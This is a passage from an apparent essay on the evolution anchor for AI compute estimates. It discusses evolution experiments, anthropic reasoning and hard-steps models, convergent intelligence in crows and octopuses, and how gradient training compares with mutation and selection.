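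The experimenters rewarded operations that EQU could build on, which might seem to have made success easy. Lenski and colleagues answered that evolutionary theory requires such rewards, because complex features evolve from simpler ones that were already useful. That is a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't show whether nature provided a similar series of rewards for intelligence. A developer would have to provide one, and the steps towards general reasoning are much harder to list than the steps towards a logical operation.

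With suitable rewards, this search needed very little computation. Each run executed about 10^10 simulated instructions, so the 50 runs with every reward in place averaged about 2 × 10^10 instructions per success.

### How common working proteins are

Evolution can do without intermediate rewards if a function is common enough to turn up by chance. In 2001, Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak measured how common one simple function is among random proteins. The function was binding to ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They made random proteins, each 80 amino acids long, and attached each to the RNA that encoded it. They washed the proteins over ATP, kept those that stuck, copied their RNA and repeated the procedure. *The Legend of ATP* reports that four families of ATP-binding proteins emerged from 6 × 10^12 random sequences. After allowing for working proteins that the procedure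 had probably lost, Keefe and Szostak estimated that about one random protein in 10^11 binds ATP as well as these do.

Proteins that bind ATP are rare among random chains of 80 amino acids, but evolution could easily find one. There are about 10^104 possible chains of that length, and roughly 10^93 of them would bind ATP, or one in 10^11. Finding one would therefore take about 10^11 trials, less than a five-hundredth of the number of cells that Lenski's flasks have produced.

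Other functions are more or less common than this:

- **Sticking to a target.** *Molecular Diversity Required for the Formation of Autocatalytic Sets* estimates from an experiment with viruses that about one short random protein in a million sticks to a given target.
- **RNA that speeds up a reaction.** *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* puts the frequency of several kinds at about one random RNA sequence in 10^12 or 10^13.
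- **Proteins that speed up a reaction.** *Selection of a promiscuous minimalist cAMP phosphodiesterase* argues that the origin of the first enzymes is hard to explain, because random proteins rarely fold into stable shapes and rarely bind biologically useful molecules.

If a trait needs several new functions and none is useful without the others, finding them by chance alone soon becomes hopeless as the number of functions grows. If each function occurs in one sequence in 10^11, finding four together would take about 10^44 trials, which is 10,000 times the upper end of Baum's estimate of how many creatures have ever lived.

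### How many routes are open

Once a protein works, evolution can improve it one mutation at a time, but only in some orders. Daniel Weinreich and colleagues tested this in 2006 with an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics. Five mutations together make it about 100,000 times more effective against the drug cefotaxime. *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability* explains that the researchers built all 32 combinations of these mutations and measured the resistance each one gave. The five mutations can occur in 120 orders, and only 18 of these raised resistance at every step. Only one of the mutations increased resistance regardless of which others were present.

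*Antibiotics as selectors and accelerators of diversity in the mechanisms of resistance* reports a similar result for another enzyme, which reached its highest level of resistance only when two antibiotics were present at once. It concludes that evolution can use only a small fraction of the possible routes.

That doesn't necessarily make the search slow, because a population needs only one route. The 18 open routes are 15 per cent of the total. Papkou and colleagues found a similar share in their much larger landscape, where 21 per cent of the shortest routes from five mutations away were open. Weinreich's count also leaves out routes with detours through other mutations, neutral steps or double mutations. Having few open routes mainly makes evolution more predictable, since separate populations tend to take the same ones. But the experiment compared a working enzyme with a version known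 to be better, so it can't show how often enzymes have no route to an improvement.

### Multicellular yeast

Evolution can also make changes that seem much larger than improving an enzyme. The move from single cells to multicellular bodies is one of evolution's major transitions, and William Ratcliff and colleagues reproduced its first stage in 2012. They grew brewer's yeast in tubes of liquid, let the cells settle for a few minutes each day and used only the cells at the bottom to start the next culture. This favored clusters, which sink faster than single cells. Within 60 days, all ten populations had evolved clusters shaped like snowflakes.

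According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, single-celled yeast can evolve into multicellular clusters in as little as seven days, through a single mutation. The mutation disables the gene *ACE2*, so new cells stay attached to their mothers. The clusters reproduce by breaking apart, and each branch that breaks off descends from one cell. The cells in a cluster are therefore usually genetically identical, so selection can act on clusters as if they were individuals. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* cites a study in which the clusters became up to 20,000 times larger over 600 rounds of selection.

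The starting organism made this transition easy. Yeast has a rigid cell wall, and each new cell grows out of its mother cell and stays attached until enzymes cut the connection. Forming clusters only required breaking a gene needed for this cutting, which is much easier than building a new one. A yeast gene typically breaks about once in ten million cell divisions, so a tube of hundreds of millions of cells soon includes some with a broken copy. Yeasts also descend from multicellular fungi and may have kept useful features from them, although Ratcliff and colleagues later evolved clusters in a single-celled alga whose ancestors were probably never multicellular.

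How long yeast takes to evolve multicellularity depends on the species. *Multispecies interactions shape the transition to multicellularity* found multicellular clusters in all six populations of a dairy yeast after seven days, but not until day 19 in brewer's yeast. Brewer's yeast may be slower because its cells can carry a second, working copy of the gene, which hides the effect of a broken one. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* reported clusters in all ten of its dairy yeast populations within about 70 generations, but their ancestor already clumped very slightly.

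Snowflake yeast is also much simpler than an animal. It has no tissues or nervous system, and its cells don't develop into many different roles. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* stresses that selecting for fast settling isn't meant to copy any particular condition in nature. The experiments show that the first stage of a major transition can be easy when selection rewards it directly, but the later stages may have been much harder.

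### Breeding for brains and learning

Researchers have also selected animals for traits closer to intelligence. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes how Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies. Brain size can't be measured in a living fish, so the researchers let each pair breed, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They started with three groups of 75 pairs and bred from the offspring of the quarter of pairs with the largest brains and the quarter with the smallest.

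*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that the large-brained and small-brained lines differed in relative brain size by 9 per cent after two generations, and *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports a difference of 13.6 per cent in the fourth. Large-brained females were better at learning to tell two symbols from four to get food. Sue Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this showed a link between larger brains and better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013).

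The larger brains had drawbacks. Large-brained fish had smaller guts, by about 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females, and produced 19 per cent fewer offspring in their first brood. In more natural conditions, *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found a survival benefit only in females.

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki selected fruit flies for learning ability in 2002. They offered flies two fruit-flavoured jellies to lay eggs on, one containing bitter quinine. A few hours later, they offered the same flavours without quinine and raised the next generation from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which flavour had been bitter therefore had more offspring. From about generation 15, the populations clearly avoided that flavour. By the end of the experiment, after 51 generations, the flies learned faster and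 remembered longer, and the improvement extended to flavours their ancestors had not encountered in the experiment.

Mery and Kawecki reported in 2003 that better learning also had a drawback, because larvae from the high-learning lines survived less well than others when food was scarce. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection* reports faster improvement in a similar experiment on parasitic wasps. Only females that remembered which colour had led them to a host could breed, and learning had improved in all four selected lines within ten generations.

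These rates are far faster than those in human evolution. If selection for larger and smaller brains contributed equally to the guppies' 9 per cent difference, brain size changed by about 2.2 per cent per generation. At that rate, a brain would triple in size in about 50 generations. Our ancestors' brains took about 240,000 generations to grow from chimpanzee size to ours, almost 5,000 times as long.

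Selecting directly for a trait can also take very little computation. If 1,500 breeding guppies each lived for four months and each brain performed 10^10 FLOP/s, the experiment used about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about 21 orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor, although the result was far more modest than human intelligence.

### Why these rates don't carry over to human intelligence

The guppies could not have kept changing at 2.2 per cent per generation for long. The researchers were selecting among genetic differences that already existed in the population, so they didn't have to wait for new mutations. Such differences eventually run out, and the disadvantages grow as a trait moves further from its normal range.

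The breeders also selected for a single trait, whereas a wild animal's survival depends on its whole body and a great deal of luck. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what a directed search could do than of how fast evolution searched. They can help estimate how much computation a developer might save, but it would be a mistake to treat the guppies' rate as typical of evolution and conclude that human intelligence was easy to evolve.

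Bacteria have far more opportunities to mutate than our ancestors did. At typical mutation rates, one of Lenski's populations produces any particular single-letter change about once every 400 generations, or two months. A population of 10,000 early humans would have produced one about once every 15,000 generations, or 375,000 years. Humans can combine mutations from different parents, which Lenski's bacteria can't, so human evolution need not have been slower overall. But the two populations evolve so differently that a rate measured in one is a poor guide to the other.

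The flasks are also a much simpler environment than nature. Discover's *Lessons from a 28 Year-Long Evolutionary Experiment* quotes Lenski's warning that the work is "in no way an attempt to understand E. coli in the natural world". The experiments also can't measure how much progress evolution makes per FLOP. Bacteria and yeast have no neurons, so the evolution anchor assigns them no computation, however many new traits they evolve.

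Experimenters also tend to choose traits they expect to change. Lenski writes that he prefers projects that will probably produce usable data over ones that might fail completely. This is sensible when an experiment takes years, but published results probably overstate how quickly evolution finds new traits in general as a result.

Finally, even the longest experiment is too short to show the hardest steps. Its twelve populations have each evolved for 82,500 generations, or about a million generations in total, and citrate use evolved only once. An innovation that takes a single population a hundred million generations on average would have had about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in at least one of the twelve.

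## Whether intelligence on Earth was a lucky outcome

Lenski's group knows that eleven of its twelve populations never evolved citrate use, but nobody can count the planets where animals evolved without becoming intelligent. Shulman and Bostrom contrast a "non-hard" scenario, in which most planets with life produce human-level intelligence, with a "hard" one, in which only 1 in 10^1000 does, through extraordinary luck. In both scenarios, every civilisation that studies its own past finds that evolution produced intelligence. The physicist Brandon Carter warned in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983) that biologists risk misreading the evolutionary record if they ignore such selection effects.

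The problem doesn't affect every trait. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably live on a planet without it. The presence of sonar is therefore evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve, but the presence of intelligence doesn't show the same about intelligence.

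The evolution anchor includes only the computation that took place on Earth, so the computation needed to copy evolution is the anchor divided by p, the chance that a rerun produces intelligence. In the hard scenario, where p is 10^-1000, that would be 10^1041 FLOP instead of 10^41.

### Two rules for reasoning from our own existence

Philosophers disagree about what we can infer from our existence, and two rules dominate the debate. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of actual observers, called the reference class. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that, because you exist, you should favour hypotheses under which more observers exist.

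Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates 1,000 people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people, and you later learn that your room is among the first ten.

| Rule | Odds before you learn your room | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | Even | 100 to 1 for heads |
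| SSA with SIA | 100 to 1 for tails | Even |

Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1 per cent of people are after tails, so learning that you are in one of those rooms favours heads by 100 to 1. Under SIA, the starting odds favour tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates 100 times as many people, so the two effects cancel.

Suppose that 1,000 planets have life, and that two hypotheses seem equally likely at first. Under the first, 500 of the planets produce a civilisation, and under the second, only one does. If the reference class consists of civilisations, SSA leaves them equally likely, because under both hypotheses every civilisation is on a planet that produced one. SIA makes the first hypothesis 500 times as likely as the second.

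The choice of reference class can change SSA's result. Suppose the class also includes the animals on all 1,000 planets, which vastly outnumber the members of civilisations. Belonging to a civilisation is then about 500 times as likely under the first hypothesis, so SSA favours it as strongly as SIA does. Shulman and Bostrom mostly use narrower classes, such as humans or evolved intelligent beings.

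The self-indication assumption (SIA) would make the probability of the hard scenario negligible, but it would do so almost regardless of the evidence. Even if biological evidence made hard intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as the alternative, SIA would still leave it 10^976 times less probable. SIA also implies that if there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, it certainly does.

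Even under SIA, the age of our planet and the absence of visible aliens are evidence against intelligence evolving very easily. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, fewer civilisations would arise on a planet only after 4.5 billion years, and an earlier civilisation might already have settled Earth. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think SIA could favour an intermediate difficulty, at which evolution succeeds fairly reliably but takes billions of years.

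Researchers also disagree about whether our existence is evidence at all. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) describes Carter's argument about the origin of life. Carter assigns a probability of 1 to the observation that life exists on Earth, whether its origin was easy or hard, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds of the two hypotheses unchanged. The paper objects that this runs into the "problem of old evidence" in philosophy of science. Astronomers knew about Mercury's odd orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity. If every known fact had a probability of 1 under every theory, the orbit could not have supported general relativity.

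The debate continues in papers such as *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), which models a set of habitable planets on which life may or may not begin. An upper bound should hold under the less favourable rule, so it is safer to assume that our existence is no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, and to look for evidence that is unaffected by the selection effect.

### What the timing of evolution reveals

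The late appearance of humans is one source of evidence about whether intelligence was a lucky outcome. Carter noticed that our evolution took about half of the Sun's ten-billion-year lifetime. Biology and the physics of stars have no obvious connection, so the time intelligence typically needs to evolve could be far shorter or far longer than that lifetime. If it were far shorter, we would expect to find ourselves on a young planet. If it were far longer, intelligence would evolve only on a few lucky planets, often late in their star's life. Carter concluded that intelligence typically needs much longer than a planet has.

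In Carter's model, evolution has to complete a series of hard steps, each of which would take longer on average than the planet's whole habitable lifetime. The chance of completing n of them in order within time T is roughly

P ≈ T^n / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

where a₁ to aₙ are the average waiting times. With two steps that each take 100 billion years on average and a planet that stays habitable for 5.5 billion, the chance is about 1 in 660. If the planet lasted twice as long, the chance would be about four times as high.

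The model also predicts that on the rare planets that succeed, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, with about as much time left after the last step as between steps. The economist Robin Hanson explained this with the example of a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about burglars who open all five. In one such success, the three hardest locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. A lock that normally takes a million years would also take 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful cases, because a burglar who spent longer on it would have run out of time.

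Earth should remain habitable for about another 1.1 billion years, because the Sun is growing brighter. Humans therefore appeared about 80 per cent of the way through Earth's habitable period. The table shows how likely intelligence is to evolve at least that early on a planet where it evolves before the habitable period ends.

| Number of hard steps | Average finishing time, as a share of the window | Chance of finishing by 80 per cent |
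|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 75% | 51% |
| 7 | 88% | 21% |
| 20 | 95% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 2 in 10 billion |

The point at which we appeared in Earth's habitable period fits a handful of hard steps well, and there can't have been hundreds if the model is right. Shulman puts the likely number between zero and seven. Mark Xu, who summarized Shulman and Bostrom's paper, estimated about five, based on Earth's age of roughly five billion years and the billion or so habitable years that remain.

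The timing is evidence that evolution didn't depend on a long run of lucky accidents at every stage from worms to humans. But it limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. A step that takes ten billion years on average looks the same in the record as one that takes ten trillion, although the second is a thousand times less likely to occur in time.

### Improbable steps or a slow planet

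*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) traces the idea of hard steps to Carter, who proposed two, the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". Later authors suggested many others. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) identifies the five most popular candidates as the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. This roughly matches the even spacing that Carter's model predicts.

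However, Mills and colleagues think the spacing has a different cause. Carter assumed that conditions on Earth stayed constant, but the air contained almost no oxygen for the first half of the planet's history. Complex cells and animals could not have evolved much earlier than that. Judging by the highest places where people live permanently, humans need at least 53 per cent of today's oxygen level, which Earth has had reliably for only about 400 million years. On this view, each transition was likely once conditions allowed it, and humans appeared late because suitable conditions took a long time to develop.

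The other main argument for hard steps is that each candidate seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give several reasons why a likely event might leave just one surviving example:

- **Lost evidence.** Other lineages may have made the same transition and died out. Nearly all algae and plants descend from one ancient cell that captured a photosynthetic bacterium. A small group of amoebas captured a different one about 100 million years ago, but only three known species have it. If this had happened a billion years earlier and the group had died out, biologists would probably never have found out.
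- **Competition.** The first lineage to make a transition may occupy the available habitats and leave no room for a second.
- **Changed conditions.** A transition can destroy the conditions that made it possible. Life probably began in air without oxygen, and photosynthesis later filled the air with it.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved Carter's model. The Earth-system scientist Andrew Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that slow changes to the planet mattered and adds them to the model as periods when the next step can't occur. If these delays total D years, the last of n steps occurs on average at

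(n × T + D) / (n + 1)

If Earth is habitable for 5.7 billion years in total and there were no delays, humans appeared about when the model predicts for four hard steps. With 1.5 billion years of delays, the best fit falls to two or three hard steps. Watson's candidates for these steps are photosynthesis, complex cells and the combination of traits that separates humans from other animals.

Oxygen can explain why there were no humans a billion years ago, but not why none appeared for most of the past 400 million years. Watson similarly sees no fundamental reason why a species capable of technology could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. That period also covers most of the history of nervous systems, so it matters most for the evolution anchor.

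Telescopes may eventually help settle part of the dispute. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich air to be common on old Earth-like planets, while Watson expects almost none of them to have it. But either result would mainly concern photosynthesis, which AI developers don't have to reinvent, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of evolving it wouldn't raise their costs. The p that matters to them is the chance of reaching human-level intelligence once animals with nervous systems exist.

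### What crows and octopuses can rule out

The selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors became intelligent, but not that other lineages on Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom therefore treat convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same kind of trait, as some of the best available evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

Suppose that under one hypothesis, only one in a million planets with a civilisation also evolve a second lineage as clever as a crow, and that under another, nearly all do. Finding such a lineage on Earth favours the second hypothesis by about a million to one.

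Apes are poor evidence for this purpose. They owe most of their intelligence to ancestors they share with us, so they count as part of the same success. Crows and octopuses are better:

- **Crows.** Their last common ancestor with humans lived about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without training. Wild crows make tools and use deception to protect hidden food.
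- **Octopuses.** They have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they use tools and communicate by changing their appearance. Their lineage separated from ours when both were still simple worms.

The evidence from crows would be weaker if that ancestor already had the essential circuits. Neurons in the mammalian cortex form neat layers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence evolved at least twice in vertebrate animals* (2025), birds have clumps of neurons without obvious layers, and anatomists a century ago took this as a sign that bird behaviour was mostly reflex. In the 1960s, Harvey Karten began mapping the circuits of pigeons and other birds and comparing them with those of mammals. He found striking similarities and argued that both groups had inherited the circuits from a common ancestor.

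Two studies published in *Science* in 2025 support a more independent origin. Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues found that sensory circuits in chicks, geckos and mice have similar functions, but their neurons form at different times and in different regions of the embryo. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues at Heidelberg University used gene activity to catalogue the cell types in the bird pallium, which corresponds to the brain region containing our cortex. Quanta reports that they found circuits resembling those of mammals but built from different kinds of neurons.

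Birds and mammals inherited some parts of their brain circuits from a common ancestor. University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals* explains that the neurons that transmit signals through the pallium mostly evolved separately, though a few types are similar in both groups. The neurons that inhibit others have changed little over hundreds of millions of years. The common ancestor also had a pallium that evolution could enlarge. Crows are therefore good evidence that evolution could build advanced circuits more than once from that starting point, but not that the starting point was easy to evolve.

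Octopuses and humans last shared an ancestor further back, when animals had very simple nervous systems. Together, crows and octopuses make it very unlikely that a hard step lies between those early animals and the level of a crow, provided that crow and octopus intelligence is similar enough to the kind that led to ours. Shulman and Bostrom compare a dissimilar kind of intelligence to chess programs, which beat people at chess but are hard to adapt to anything else.

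Convergent evolution can't rule out the possibility that all these lineages inherited the same lucky trait from a common ancestor. Eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, but all of them use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. That ancestor's neurons might similarly have had some improbable feature that made large brains possible. This would matter to an AI developer only if artificial neural networks lacked the feature and engineers couldn't easily add it.

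Convergence also can't show that the last stage was easy, because no other living species has human-level intelligence. But this isn't strong evidence that the stage was hard, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following by taking over their habitats or driving them to extinction. Mills and colleagues suggest this could have happened to our close relatives, perhaps including the Neanderthals. They also cite a comparative study by Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke, which found no higher mental ability in humans that lacks some precursor in other animals. This makes a hard last stage less likely, but a small improvement in several abilities at once could still have been rare.

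### How large the correction for luck could be

Erdil raised a problem for the evolution anchor in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. If Earth was one of many planets where evolution could have produced intelligence, the anchor should also include the computation from planets where it failed, and an infinite universe could contain any number of those.

John Schulman (a different person from Carl Shulman) replied that running N separate searches and choosing the best is far less useful than running one search for N times as long. The correction should therefore be much smaller than N. A two-step example shows why. Suppose each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring during one planet's lifetime, and the second can't occur before the first:

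- **Many planets.** Both steps occur in the right order on only about one planet in two million, so a developer would need to simulate about two million planets.
- **One long run.** A single planet that stays habitable takes about 1,000 lifetimes to complete the first step and another 1,000 to complete the second. The total is 2,000 lifetimes, a thousand times less computation.

During one long run, evolution can keep the first step while it searches for the second, but it has to start again on each new planet. A developer who could recognise the first success could get the same benefit from parallel runs by copying it into all the others.

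To estimate how lucky Earth was, Erdil used Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, which tries to explain why we see no civilisations spreading through space. In its median scenario, such a civilisation arises on about one planet in 10^20. Since the chance of completing n hard steps grows with the nth power of the available time, a single planet would need about 10^(20/n) times as long to have a good chance of success:

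| Number of hard steps | How much longer one run would have to be |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 times |
| 3 | 5 million times |
| 6 | 2,000 times |
| 12 | 50 times |

Ahuja and Schmidt report that Hanson estimated about six steps, with a plausible range of three to twelve. They also report that Erdil concluded the correction is probably within six orders of magnitude, which would raise the anchor to at most 10^47 FLOP. The simple formula gives a slightly larger correction, 6.7 orders of magnitude for three steps.

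The lower end of Erdil's range is no correction. Erdil argued that hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart, whereas the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared within the last ten million years. If the change from apes to humans had been a hard step, there would have to be about 100 hard steps, which would conflict with the timing of human evolution. Xu also thought it unlikely that enlarging our ancestors' brains involved a hard step.

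This argument depends on when the wait for the last step began. An improbable change can happen quickly once it starts, so the six million years of human evolution could be the end of a much longer wait. If only apes could have taken the step, the wait began about 20 million years ago. Since Earth has another 1.1 billion habitable years, a hard step had only about a 2 per cent chance of happening so early. But if many animals of the past 500 million years could have taken it, the chance is about 31 per cent, which is unremarkable. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude only that there was at most one hard step after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

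The upper end of the range is also uncertain. The estimate of one planet in 10^20 covers the luck needed for everything from the origin of life to a civilisation that spreads through space, and a developer has to repeat only part of that. If there were six equally hard steps and only the last came after the first neurons, the correction would be a factor of about 2,000. But the steps need not be equally hard, and we can't tell from their timing which was the hardest. A developer could ignore the luck if nearly all of it was in the origin of life, but the correction could far exceed six orders of magnitude if it was in the last step. If only one step remained, a single long run would also have no advantage over many short ones.

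The figure of 10^20 is open to doubt because it depends on Hanson's explanation for why we see no aliens. Mills and colleagues note that most researchers who search for alien signals aren't surprised to have found none, since they have examined so little of the sky in enough detail.

Which step depended on luck also affects which computation a developer would have to repeat. Suppose that only apes could have taken the last step, and that it succeeds once in a million attempts. A developer who had already evolved ape-like brains could save them and repeat only what followed. By the earlier estimate, the brains of apes and early humans performed about 2 × 10^33 FLOP in the last six million years, so a million attempts would take 2 × 10^39 FLOP, or 2 per cent of the evolution anchor. If each attempt instead had to include all the animals of the past 500 million years, a million attempts would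 take nearly 10^47 FLOP.

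## How gradient-based training compares with mutation and selection

AI developers train models with gradients, whereas copying evolution would require compute for its failed attempts, for simple animals such as worms, and for millions of generations. The factor r, the progress that training makes per FLOP relative to evolution, therefore depends largely on how much more information a gradient provides than a round of mutation and selection does.

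### One derivative, many parameters

Suppose a model has three parameters, a, b and c, all currently 1, and predicts 2a + 3b + c. The prediction is 6, the right answer is 10, and the error is the square of the difference, or 16. By calculus, a small increase in the prediction would reduce the error at a rate of 8. The prediction rises by 2 for each unit of a, by 3 for each unit of b and by 1 for each unit of c, so raising them would reduce the error at rates of 16, 24 and 8. The rate of 8 is calculated once and used for all three parameters. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a gradient, saves work by reusing calculations in this way throughout a large network.

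Now suppose we can only change the parameters at random and measure the error. If we raise a and c by 0.01 and lower b by 0.01, the effects cancel and the error stays at 16. If we raise a and b by 0.01 and lower c by 0.01, the error falls to 15.68, but we can't tell from this that lowering c was a mistake. Each trial measures the slope in only one direction, so working out all three slopes takes three trials, and doing the same for GPT-3 would take 175 billion.

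Computing a full gradient takes only about as much computation as three trials. Of the six FLOP per parameter in the usual rule of thumb for training, two compute the output, which is all a trial needs, and four compute the gradient. According to *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011), a program can find all the derivatives of any function built from differentiable steps with at most four times the computation of the function itself.

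### A penalty that grows with the number of parameters

A search without derivatives can still imitate a gradient. It picks a random direction u, measures the slope in that direction, and moves along u in proportion to the slope. If g is the true gradient of a function with n parameters, the estimate is

estimate = (g · u) u

where each component of u is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate equals g on average, but most of any single estimate points in irrelevant directions. Its squared length averages n + 2 times that of g.

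The irrelevant movement does harm because slopes change as the parameters move. If the slope changes by at most L per unit of distance, a step of size h reduces the error on average by at least

h|g|² − ½Lh²(n + 2)|g|²

The best choice of h is 1 / (L(n + 2)), which guarantees an average reduction of |g|² / (2L(n + 2)). With an exact gradient, the n + 2 in both formulas becomes 1. Using random directions therefore takes about n times as many steps for the same guaranteed progress.

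Nesterov proved a penalty of this size for smooth, bowl-shaped functions, and later published a fuller version with Vladimir Spokoiny. In one test, ordinary gradient descent took 7,654 steps and the random method took about 4n times as many, probably because of a conservative step size. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, showed that no method using only scores can avoid the penalty in general. In the noisy problems they studied, error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps. Using scores instead of gradients makes the error larger by a factor of √n, so reaching the same accuracy takes n times as many steps.

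A search can also test N directions at once and average the estimates, which reduces the factor n + 2 to 1 + (n + 1)/N. With a million parameters and 1,000 directions, each step makes about a thousandth of the progress of a gradient step. With a million directions, it makes about half. Until N approaches n, testing more directions at once reduces the number of steps but barely changes the total number of trials.

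Selection is similarly inefficient in MacKay's model of a genome with 10^8 positions, even with recombination. A population of 100,000 that doubles and is then halved by selection every generation would produce about four billion offspring in the 20,000 generations it needs, or 40 per position. A gradient would show which version was better at every position at once.

If the full penalty applied to GPT-3, training it with random directions would take about 5 × 10^34 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^23. That is still less than a millionth of the evolution anchor.

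### Selection as a noisy gradient

Under some simplifying assumptions, mutation and selection also follow the gradient on average. Suppose a genome is a list of continuous numbers, each mutation is tiny and equally likely to point in any direction, and a mutant is more likely to replace its parent the greater its advantage in fitness. For every uphill mutation, the opposite mutation is just as likely to arise but less likely to survive. Movements at right angles to the gradient don't affect fitness, so they cancel out, and the average step points along the gradient.

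For tiny mutations, the chance that a mutant replaces the original is roughly ½ + k × (fitness advantage), where k measures the strength of selection. If mutations have variance σ² in every direction, the average step is therefore kσ² times the fitness gradient.

The argument extends to large populations if each mutation spreads or disappears before the next one arises. It also works for many mutations at once if recombination mixes them thoroughly and none changes the benefit of another. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) reports a similar equivalence for algorithms based on a standard biological model of adaptation.

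Real evolution breaks most of these conditions. Fitness depends on rivals and predators that are also evolving, mutations affect one another's benefits, and populations split into species. The randomness in ordinary training also differs from the randomness in the proof. Training uses a sample of the data for each step, which can push two parameters up and down together, whereas the mutations in the proof change every parameter independently.

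Even where the conditions hold, agreement on average is a weak kind of equivalence. If only the slope distinguishes one direction from another, any search by small, symmetrical trials will follow the gradient on average. The proof doesn't cover the noise, which causes the penalty of n. In a space of 10^8 dimensions, the component of a typical mutation along the gradient is only about a ten-thousandth of the mutation's length.

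The size of mutations matters too. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proved that the average update approaches the true gradient if mutations in each parameter shrink faster than 1/√n as the number of parameters, n, grows. If they shrink more slowly, the update can grow without limit, even on smooth functions. Engineers can choose the mutation size, but evolution can't make a change smaller than one letter of DNA, even if that change has a large effect.

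### What each method can learn in principle

Computer scientists have also studied which tasks evolution could master at all. In 2009, Leslie Valiant gave evolvability a formal definition that is separate from the biological one. In Valiant's model, n zeros and ones describe the conditions an organism faces, and an ideal function f gives the best response, +1 or −1, to each condition x. The genome encodes the organism's own response function, q. Its performance is

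performance = average of f(x) × q(x)

Performance is 1 for an organism that always responds ideally and about 0 for one that guesses. In each generation, mutation produces a limited set of variants without using any information about f, the ideal response function. Selection estimates the variants' performance from limited experience and picks at random among those clearly better than the current organism, or among those roughly equal to it if none is better.

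A class of ideal functions is evolvable in Valiant's sense if this process almost always gets close to perfect performance, for every function in the class and from any starting point. The numbers of variants, experiences and generations must all be polynomial in n, so they can grow like n² or n³ but not like 2^n.

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that these classes are exactly the ones an algorithm can learn from correlation queries. In a correlation query, the algorithm proposes a function and receives an estimate of its correlation with f, but not the right response to any particular condition. One half of the proof is easy, because measuring a variant's performance is a correlation query. For the other half, Feldman designed mutations so that selection among them determines the answers to the algorithm's queries and the genome stores those answers.

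Parity is the classic example of a function that can't be learned efficiently from overall scores alone. Suppose there are 100 switches, and the right response depends on whether an even or odd number of switches in some hidden group are on. Any two groups give the same response for exactly half of the switch settings, so a guess that is wrong about only one switch scores no better than a coin toss, and getting closer to the right group doesn't improve the score. If the group is chosen at random, any given function typically has a correlation of only about 10^-15 with the right response, which would take around 10^30 experiences to detect. A learner that could see individual examples would need only slightly more than 100 of them, because it could find the group by solving simultaneous equations.

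Gradients don't automatically escape this limit. A gradient averaged over all the data is a set of correlations between the correct answers and functions that the network determines, so for parity it is almost zero. In 2021, Emmanuel Abbe, Pritish Kamath and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on how precisely the program calculates gradients and how many examples it averages at each step. With enough precision for the number of examples, gradient-based training can learn anything that any efficient method can learn from examples, though the proof relies on networks specially built to imitate other learning programs. Ordinary networks still struggle with large parities. If the batches are large and the precision is coarse, gradient-based training can do no more than a learner that receives only approximate averages, which can't learn parity.

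These results make evolution and ordinary training look more similar than the penalty of n suggests, because any polynomial slowdown is acceptable in the theory. A method that needs 175 billion times as many steps can still count as efficient. The model is also far from practice. *Evolving a Vector Space with any Generating Set* (2017) remarked that the large body of work on it up to 2016 had not produced a stochastic algorithm that people could realistically implement.

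### Evolution strategies for language models

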